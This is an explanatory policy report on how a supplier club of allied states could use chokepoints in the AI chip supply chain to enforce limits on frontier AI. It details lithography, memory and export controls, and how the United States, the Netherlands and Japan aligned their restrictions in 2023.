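# Allied control of the chip supply chain as a way to enforce limits on frontier AI

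## Why look for something between one country's rules and a global agreement?

The United States and a handful of its partners make the chipmaking machines, memory and processors that developers need to train the most advanced AI. If those countries agreed on terms for selling them, they could in principle hold developers elsewhere to the limits they set at home, without waiting for every government to sign a treaty. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan set a partial precedent by agreeing to join the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. That agreement covered exports but placed no limits on the three countries' own AI companies.

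### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training runs that produce them. A general-purpose system like Anthropic's Claude can both write software and summarise a contract, unlike a program that only reads mammograms. Limits on frontier AI could include compulsory safety tests before a large training run begins, or a cap on the number of calculations a developer may use in one run.

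To train a model, a developer passes a very large body of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but a frontier training run needs an enormous amount of it. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count it as one of four ingredients of AI, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. On the figures they use, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of between 37 and 90 over thirteen years. Developers made up the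 difference by spending more, mostly on more chips. They had good reason to, since measured performance improves fairly smoothly as compute grows, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

Training a frontier model requires many chips working in parallel. A run that takes 20,000 chips a hundred days would take a single chip about 5,500 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training requires perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), but that only a few are needed to run the finished model. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A government that wants to control frontier AI through hardware therefore does best to act before training finishes.

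Hardware suits this purpose better than the other ingredients for physical reasons. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power connection. A chip's owner can cut off a user, and two users cannot occupy the same processor at once. An algorithm has neither property, because once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent. Very few companies can make the best chips, which also sets hardware apart.

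Controlling compute is still an imperfect way to limit frontier AI. Some data centres are underground or inside other industrial sites, and satellite photographs can't show what the computers inside a building are calculating. The amount of compute used to train a model is also only a rough guide to what the model can do.

### How a national rule leaks

When a rule stops an activity, leakage is the share of that activity that reappears where the rule does not apply. If a country's rule stops 100 units at home and 30 reappear abroad, leakage is 30%, and the activity falls by 70 units worldwide rather than 100.

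A low leakage rate is necessary for a good limit on frontier AI, but it may not be enough, because the concentration of the leaked compute also matters. Thirty units spread over thirty modest projects may matter little, while the same thirty units in one training run could produce the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent.

AI development can escape a national rule if companies relocate, if they use foreign data centres remotely, or if rivals abroad catch up. Companies themselves bring up relocation. OpenAI told a British consultation on copyright that AI development is inherently international and that companies choose strategically where to train. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such warnings as part of a wider, mistaken belief that safety oversight slows development prohibitively, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. Some scepticism is fair, since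 firms that dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave. But a firm can move a training run without moving its headquarters. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that many American frontier companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get round regulations and taxes, and ask whether these structures would make it harder for a government to shut down dangerous work.

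Remote use requires even less movement, because a developer in one country can rent processors in another and send its instructions over the internet. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经) described the practice in August 2026 in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Chinese companies face rising risk in using Southeast Asian computing power"). People in the data-centre trade told the magazine that many Chinese AI firms train their models abroad, because training needs the best chips, and run the finished models at home. This was mostly legal under the American export rules of the time, because they governed the movement of goods and no goods moved. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to treat remote access as an export, but the bill was still before the Senate.

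By November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China because they feared tighter US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The US tightened its rules within days, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Much of the burden falls on countries that host the chips but don't make them. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) names Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

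If one country slows its AI developers, developers elsewhere carry on and eventually do the work it held back, even if nothing crosses a border. How long that takes depends on the size of the country's lead. Barnett and Scher, who want an eventual worldwide halt, think an American halt on its own would probably not stay stable for this reason. They still see a use for one, because the lead would give the United States time to negotiate, and what it gave up by stopping would show other governments that it was serious.

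In November 2026, Anthropic gave a small example of acting alone by delaying the training of its next model. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which explains why he wants AI development to slow down. The delay covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve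 months ahead of Chinese models.

The effect on the world's timetable looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the delay holds back only part of one company's work. The estimate is therefore not a leakage rate, and the choice of what to delay matters a good deal. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next one. The same forecasters expect that keeping up this wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

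Anthropic chose this delay without any law requiring it. The company can end it at any time, and its competitors need not follow. A national law would at least bind every developer in the country, so none would have to fear losing ground to a domestic rival, but it would not bind foreign developers. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. The two disagree about what to do, but both see the size of the lead as a limit on what the United States can safely do alone.

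### Why a global agreement is slow

If every country able to train frontier models accepted the same limit, training could not move to a country without one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

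Political support for limits on frontier AI was weak in the autumn of 2026. After several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. President Trump indicated no interest, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer expects that Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline falls far short of a limit on training.

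Even willing governments would need time, because each would want proof that the others were complying. The methods for proving this are immature, and the most thorough would bring foreign inspectors into data centres, some of which may be on military sites. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can agree to intrusive monitoring, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it at nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept it for AI today.

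A large country that refuses to join a global agreement gives others a reason not to sign, since they would be restricting themselves while a competitor stayed free. If the others sign anyway, it can host the projects and researchers that the agreement displaces. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, which gives some idea of the terms a country of that size can demand.

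A country's refusal to join matters little, though, if it has no large data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres from which cloud companies rent out computing) in only 39 countries, and regions with GPUs in 30. China and the United States together had 49 GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Universal agreement is therefore not strictly necessary. The consent of a few governments would cover most of the relevant data centres, and the hard question is what to do if a country with many of them refuses.

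### The supplier club

A supplier club is a small group of states that together control essential inputs to AI chips and agree on terms for supplying them. The club would not need every government to sign on, because it could restrict the chips that developers in non-signing countries have to buy. A company that moved to a country outside the club would lose its source of new chips. A data centre in a third country would receive chips only if it agreed not to rent them to developers who ignored the rules. A rival trying to catch up would have to use older or domestically made hardware.

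Others have proposed related ideas. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a plan whose middle step is for companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and describes a possible American-led allied project to which manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively.

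A club can use its position in two ways. Denial means refusing an input to a named rival whatever that rival does. Conditional access means supplying the input to any state that adopts agreed AI rules and proves that it complies, and refusing it to others. The 2023 understanding was denial. A country under denial gains nothing by adopting safety rules and has a strong motive to build substitutes. Conditional access rewards compliance, but it works only if the excluded country believes that the chips would arrive, and if the club can check what happens to them afterwards. Goldstein and Salib propose something in between, in which Washington would threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal with China.

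The case for a club, whatever its form, rests on three claims. One is that outsiders cannot replace the inputs, at least while the limit is needed. If they can, the club gains only a delay and creates a competitor to its own industries.

The arrangement also depends on members keeping to its terms. Each gives up sales and can gain by quietly supplying what the others withhold, so their commitment has to survive changes of government and pressure from the firms that lose customers.

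The remaining claim is that the limits bind the members' own developers. Export restrictions can hold a rival back while companies inside the club train whatever they like. That changes who reaches a dangerous capability first but may do little to prevent someone from reaching it. Leicht, considering a slowdown by American industry, judged that if even one major developer did not slow down, the world would face almost as much risk as before. That developer would be working inside the club, with full access to its chips.

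## Which parts of the AI chip supply chain can a few countries withhold?

A supplier club has leverage over outsiders only where its members control a chokepoint. A chokepoint is an essential input that very few suppliers make and that the excluded country cannot replace within the period that matters. AI chip production has several chokepoints, spread across half a dozen countries.

### From design to data centre

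Engineers at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, lay out billions of transistors using specialised software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto the photoresist, and a developing fluid washes part of it away. Etching machines carve the uncovered areas, deposition machines add new films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time, and inspection machines look for defects. The factory repeats this cycle many times for each wafer. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment, according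 to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's October 2025 report on equipment sales to China.

Five companies sell most of this equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They were also the top five in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, with ASML first at $27.5 billion in revenue. McGuire (2025) writes in *Protecting the Foundation* that they supply all inspection tools and all advanced lithography, etching and deposition tools. McGuire helped develop American export controls and was urging Congress to tighten them.

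The 100% figure is a little too high. Nikon of Japan also makes advanced immersion scanners, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses them as well as ASML's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Another Japanese firm, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on tools for inspecting the masks that carry EUV patterns, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*. Both firms are Japanese, so they don't loosen the allies' hold, but Chinese etching and deposition tools could. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis of a bill to bring allied controls up to American ones, rates these tools at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese toolmakers had 21% of their home market in the second quarter of 2025 but lagged in lithography, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on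 Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The toolmakers also rely on parts that they can get from only one company or country. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, and ASML warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that a long interruption in supply would effectively put ASML out of business. McGuire adds that advanced tools from both ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make.

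A finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Only three companies supply HBM to Nvidia: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK hynix, citing Counterpoint Research, put its share of HBM shipments at 62% in the second quarter of 2025.

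The order among the three is less settled than it looks from that number. In February the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy HBM4, the newest generation, from all of them, partly because none could meet its demand alone. By June Samsung had become the first to deliver HBM4 while SK hynix struggled with qualification delays, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). SK hynix still led the overall market in August, when TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described Samsung's supply as surging. Chinese memory makers cannot expand freely because they lack equipment, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026). The allies' strength in memory therefore depends partly on their strength in chipmaking equipment.

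The last manufacturing step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC or a specialist firm mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. Server makers then build the packages into racks for data centres. A few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

In the table, the shares for processor design and fabrication are several years old, and most of the others date from 2025.

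| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Suppliers outside the allied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US and Germany) | Three firms lead | Chinese software for part of the work |
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Nvidia over 90% of data-centre GPUs by 2023, per Sastry and colleagues | Huawei |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany) | Japanese firms lead | Chinese makers, mostly for older chips |
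| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japanese firms lead; Tokyo Electron has 91% of the machines that apply it, per The Machine Behind AI | Chinese makers, mostly for older chips |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100%, per TechInsights | None |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | ASML about 83% of all lithography, per the House Select Committee on the CCP | SMEE, with no confirmed use in production |
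| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Top five toolmakers have 80–85% of all equipment sales, per the House Select Committee on the CCP | Several Chinese firms, including Naura and AMEC |
| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Lasertec (Japan) | Close to 100%, per McGuire | Very little |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% of contract production of advanced chips in 2020, per Sastry and colleagues | SMIC, at higher cost |
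| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK hynix 57% of revenue in late 2025, per SK hynix | CXMT, short of equipment |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads for AI processors | Chinese firms such as JCET |

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, the three parties to the 2023 understanding, dominate chipmaking equipment but not fabrication or memory. A coalition that wanted to withhold finished processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also need Taiwan and South Korea to join, or some way to bind their companies.

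A club of states that controlled AI chip exports would have few firms to supervise. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that agree on terms for exporting nuclear-related goods. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The comparison holds for lithography and memory but less well for wafers and packaging, and it doesn't show whether the governments concerned would agree on export terms.

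AI processors are also a tiny share of chip production. Sastry and colleagues estimated in February 2024 that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and under 1% of high-end chips. Sales of AI chips have soared since, but a rule on finished AI processors would still leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. A rule on chipmaking equipment is harder to target narrowly. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites two older ASML immersion scanners, which Chinese factories say they buy to make ordinary chips but which can also help make advanced ones.

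### How EUV and immersion DUV differ

Both kinds of lithography machine shrink a pattern and project it onto a wafer. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and pass it through a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a sharper focus. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by firing 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into a glowing plasma. An EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and ASML needs three Boeing 747s to ship one, according to McGuire.

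The wavelength limits how fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure. Engineers describe fineness by pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. In theory the smallest possible pitch is:

wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum pitch of about 71 nm. A standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a minimum pitch of about 20 nm. In practice, the smallest pitches factories achieve with either machine are somewhat larger.

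According to SemiWiki's figures, "7 nm" chips have lines at a pitch of about 40 nm. The label no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. EUV lithography can print lines at this pitch in a single exposure, which immersion lithography cannot do.

Chipmakers without EUV get around this by patterning the same layer repeatedly. They first print lines at a pitch of 80 nm, then coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line. This leaves two thin ridges in place of each line, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to 20 nm. The ridges are continuous, so the factory needs at least one further exposure to cut them to length.

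TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. SMIC has since taken this approach further with its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers, fits 108 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart chips from both processes and concluded that N+3 needs much more repeated patterning and does not match N6 on maturity or cost.

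Each extra pass occupies expensive machines and adds another chance of a defect or misalignment, and the risk is greatest for large chips. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A with no defects is e^(−DA). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, about 82% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would be flawless, but only 20% of AI processors measuring eight. Manufacturers can rescue some damaged processors by switching off the faulty sections, but this only partly closes the gap.

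TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes for this reason that N+3 works for phones but is not a viable way to make data-centre AI chips. That test may be too commercial, because SMIC already makes AI processors for Huawei with older versions of its technology, and TechInsights itself had observed that a state that wants chips for national security could ignore profit. Refusing to sell EUV machines therefore makes each working processor more expensive and reduces how many a factory can make. To stop production altogether, the allies would have to withhold immersion DUV machines as well.

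### Which suppliers have to agree

A country can block chip production alone if it is the only source of an input that factories need and cannot replace. A factory that lacks lithography machines, for example, gains nothing by buying more etching machines, because production needs both. The Netherlands can block production by withholding EUV lithography machines, and so, in principle, can Germany by withholding the Zeiss mirrors inside them. Immersion DUV machines are just as essential to a factory that has no EUV, but they have two sellers, one Dutch and one Japanese, so the two governments must act together.

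Etching and deposition machines from different makers are often substitutes. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron compete for many of the same orders, so if the United States stops the first two from selling to a Chinese factory, the factory can turn to the third. Such replacement sales are called backfilling. To prevent them, all the governments with a capable supplier have to agree, because one that holds out can undo much of the restriction. An American ban on Micron's HBM sales would likewise achieve little if the two Korean companies took over the orders. McGuire finds the same problem with components. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing vendors, and the two largest sources of such parts are the United States and Japan.

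A monopoly can also attract competitors if its owner stops selling. In October 2022 the United States restricted eleven types of advanced equipment for which no foreign substitute existed. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the United States still wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join. Dutch and Japanese firms had not made this equipment because the research would cost billions and the American incumbents would keep most of the customers. With the Americans barred from selling to China, a newcomer could have had that whole market to itself. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimate is untested because both countries agreed to join, but it suggests that a sole supplier is in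 a weaker position than it appears if an ally has the skills to become the second.

An agreement among supplier countries cannot stop an excluded country's firms from making their own substitutes. According to ChinaTalk, China could already technically replace foreign etching and deposition tools, though its machines might work more slowly and its factories would struggle to get enough of them. It has no comparable substitute for foreign lithography tools.

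### How soon each restriction bites

A ban on new tools takes longest to affect the supply of AI chips. Factories keep the machines they have, and buyers who expect a ban can stock up. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. New production lines also take years to build and equip, so a ban mostly removes chips that would have been made several years later. The eventual loss is large, because each lithography machine that isn't delivered would have printed chips for many years.

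Withholding spare parts and servicing works faster, because it also affects machines the factory already owns. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. When the US published its October 2022 rules, KLA and Lam Research withdrew dozens of support staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC and paused upgrades to its tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*.

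Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines to be inoperable within a year without such help. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and a Beijing company might supply replacement lasers. Factories can also stockpile parts or hire outside repairers, though TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* warns that outsiders may struggle to reproduce the machine makers' precision components and proprietary software.

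After the American withdrawal in 2022, Dutch and Japanese engineers kept working in advanced Chinese factories, so it does not show how those factories would cope without support for their scanners. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. A sudden withdrawal would also hurt buyers outside China. China's two main memory makers rely heavily on ASML, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting them off would raise memory prices during a worldwide shortage.

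Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) start to limit chip production when stockpiles run out. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. According to an analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Huawei would make 800,000 of its best AI processors in 2025 using a stockpile, then about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. The US government's estimate for 2025 was no more than 200,000. If the higher estimate is right, the stockpile delayed the effect of the restrictions by about a year.

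A ban on finished processors prevents an excluded developer from adding computing capacity as soon as deliveries stop. The processors already in its data centres keep working, but the developer falls behind as others expand. If the compute behind leading models kept doubling every six months, a developer that started with the same amount as the leaders and could not add chips would have a sixteenth of their compute after two years. Smuggling makes the ban less effective than this calculation implies. The Next Web contrasts a chip, which intermediaries can reroute, with a $200 million lithography machine that needs years of servicing by its maker.

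Cloud access is the quickest to withdraw. A provider can disconnect a customer almost at once, and the customer cannot stockpile computing time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a provider could also apply finer limits, such as capping the total compute a customer uses or asking for the results of a safety audit before a large deployment. But these controls only cover computers that the club's companies own or that are on its members' territory. A government whose developers train in its own data centres, on chips it already has, would be unaffected.

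## How did the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their controls in 2023?

The Netherlands stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China in 2019, according to CSIS, three years before the United States restricted chipmaking equipment on a large scale. *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the first Dutch restrictions to 2018. The Dutch already had the legal power to block these exports because EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 42 states, which includes the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member requires licences for the goods on the list and decides for itself which exports to allow.

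Immersion DUV machines were not on the Wassenaar list, so Chinese factories could go on buying them. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny China both EUV and immersion DUV machines. It wanted to hold back China's production of chips at 16 nm and below, which it judged the most useful for advanced AI. But adding immersion machines to the Wassenaar list required the consent of every member, including Russia, which made clear after its invasion of Ukraine that it would veto any changes. To extend the restrictions to these machines, the United States would have to work with a smaller group of countries outside Wassenaar.

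### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States acted alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), which restricted both AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. For equipment, the bureau drew the line at three kinds of chip, all of roughly the same technical generation:

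- logic chips, such as processors, at 16 nm or below, or with FinFET transistors (a design in which the current runs through a raised fin);
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

Eleven types of equipment are useful only for making advanced chips, and a seller needs a licence to send them to any factory in China. Most other equipment can make both old and new chips, so a seller needs a licence only if the factory makes chips beyond the thresholds. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14 nm factories lost access to all American equipment, while its 28 nm factories could still buy everything except the eleven types.

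The bureau reviews licence applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, which in practice amounts to a ban. It decides case by case if the factory's owner has its headquarters in the United States or a trusted country. Taiwanese and South Korean companies with advanced factories in China received one-year authorisations to keep buying. The rules also require American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory, even with a machine that contains nothing American. ASML therefore told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

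### How the United States controls goods made abroad

Export controls usually apply to goods as they leave a country. Most of the AI chips that Washington wanted to keep from China never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The bureau dealt with this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Under the October 2022 version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip needs an American licence if it meets all of these conditions:

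- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose main equipment is.
- Its performance exceeds the limits that the bureau set for AI chips.
- The seller knows that it is going to China, or into a computer or other equipment that is going there.

Suppose that a company in Shenzhen designs a powerful AI processor and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes the processor with American equipment, so it needs an American licence to deliver it, even if the processor never enters the United States. The bureau justified this rule by arguing that many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but are made in other countries, so ordinary controls would do little to stop them. It wrote two similar rules, one for anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer and one for 28 named Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

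Taiwan's government announced that it would support enforcement. This secured enforcement for chips, but the rule did not extend to foreign-made chipmaking machines, as Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. The bureau left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell machines that their American competitors could not, and Washington instead began trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales.

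### The talks of January 2023

CSIS gives two reasons why the United States imposed controls before its allies were ready. Chinese chip companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation would have made the controls less effective. Washington also wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it had not accepted itself.

Dutch and Japanese firms could have supplied replacements for the equipment that American companies were no longer allowed to sell, and American companies were already complaining about that prospect. According to CSIS, Washington therefore sought commitments from both allies to stop their companies from doing this and to withhold advanced lithography machines, which no American company makes. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the resulting deal included both commitments.

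Swanson quotes Emily Benson of CSIS, who said the Dutch and Japanese similarly feared that foreign competitors would replace their companies if they left the Chinese market. A joint restriction eases this fear because no member loses sales to another, but Chinese competitors remained a concern. Two days before the talks ended, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that China would develop the technology itself if it could not import it. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023).

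The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023. The governments planned no announcement, and reporters learned of the outcome from unnamed sources. Earlier that day, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had told journalists in The Hague that his government would say very little because the subject was so sensitive. The governments kept quiet mainly because they feared retaliation from China, a large customer that had used trade restrictions as punishment before. Mayer Brown adds that similar concerns led the Netherlands and Japan to draft their own measures rather than adopt the American ones.

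Officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the governments still had details to settle. The word also fit because the governments had made promises to each other but had not yet changed any law. On 14 February, a reporter asked Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, whether joining the restrictions would hurt an industry that made 33% of its foreign equipment sales in China. Nishimura replied that Japan had made no decision to tighten its controls, according to a transcript from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). On 10 March, two days after the Dutch government told parliament of its plans, he repeated the ministry's position in much the same words, but added that Japan would consider appropriate measures in light of the Dutch decision.

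This secrecy made it easier for the allies to join, but it left companies unsure what the new rules would require. ASML told its investors that it could not yet estimate the effects of rules it had not seen. The secrecy also means that outsiders have to infer the terms of the understanding from what each country later enacted.

### What Japan and the Netherlands enacted

Japan published a draft ordinance on 31 March 2023, issued the final version on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. The ordinance added 23 kinds of equipment to the list of goods that need an export licence. METI's summary divides them into eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The lithography items include immersion machines, which Nikon makes, and machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV, in which Tokyo Electron specialises.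 The inspection item covers tools for checking EUV masks, where Lasertec has a near-monopoly.

Japan agreed to restrict more deposition equipment than the United States had in October 2022. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, compared the two countries' lists in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (CISTEC, 2023), a summary of Japan's draft rules. It found that one of Japan's eleven deposition items covered about 95% or more of the advanced equipment on the American list. The other ten went beyond that list.

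The Netherlands published its regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It is much shorter because the Netherlands makes fewer kinds of equipment. It covers the more accurate immersion lithography machines, three kinds of tool for growing or depositing thin films, the protective covers for EUV masks (pellicles), and the equipment for making those covers. It also covers related software, technical knowledge and specially designed parts.

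To include immersion machines, the Dutch had to change a formula. The Wassenaar list covers a lithography machine if it can print features of 45 nm or less, and it calculates the smallest feature as:

wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

K is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how small a feature the factory can print with given optics. The Wassenaar list sets K at 0.35. At that value, the best immersion machine, with a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, has a calculated smallest feature of 50 nm and is not controlled. The Dutch regulation sets K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure, which lowers the figure for the same machine to 36 nm, so the regulation covers it.

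That change alone would have covered nearly all immersion machines, so the regulation added a second condition that a machine's overlay be 1.50 nm or better. Repeated patterning depends on overlay, which measures how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Older immersion machines with an overlay slightly worse than 1.50 nm remained free to export.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
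|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Equipment covered | Eleven advanced types, plus anything for a factory making chips beyond the thresholds | 23 items, including immersion lithography | More accurate immersion lithography, three kinds of film tool, EUV pellicles and equipment for making them |
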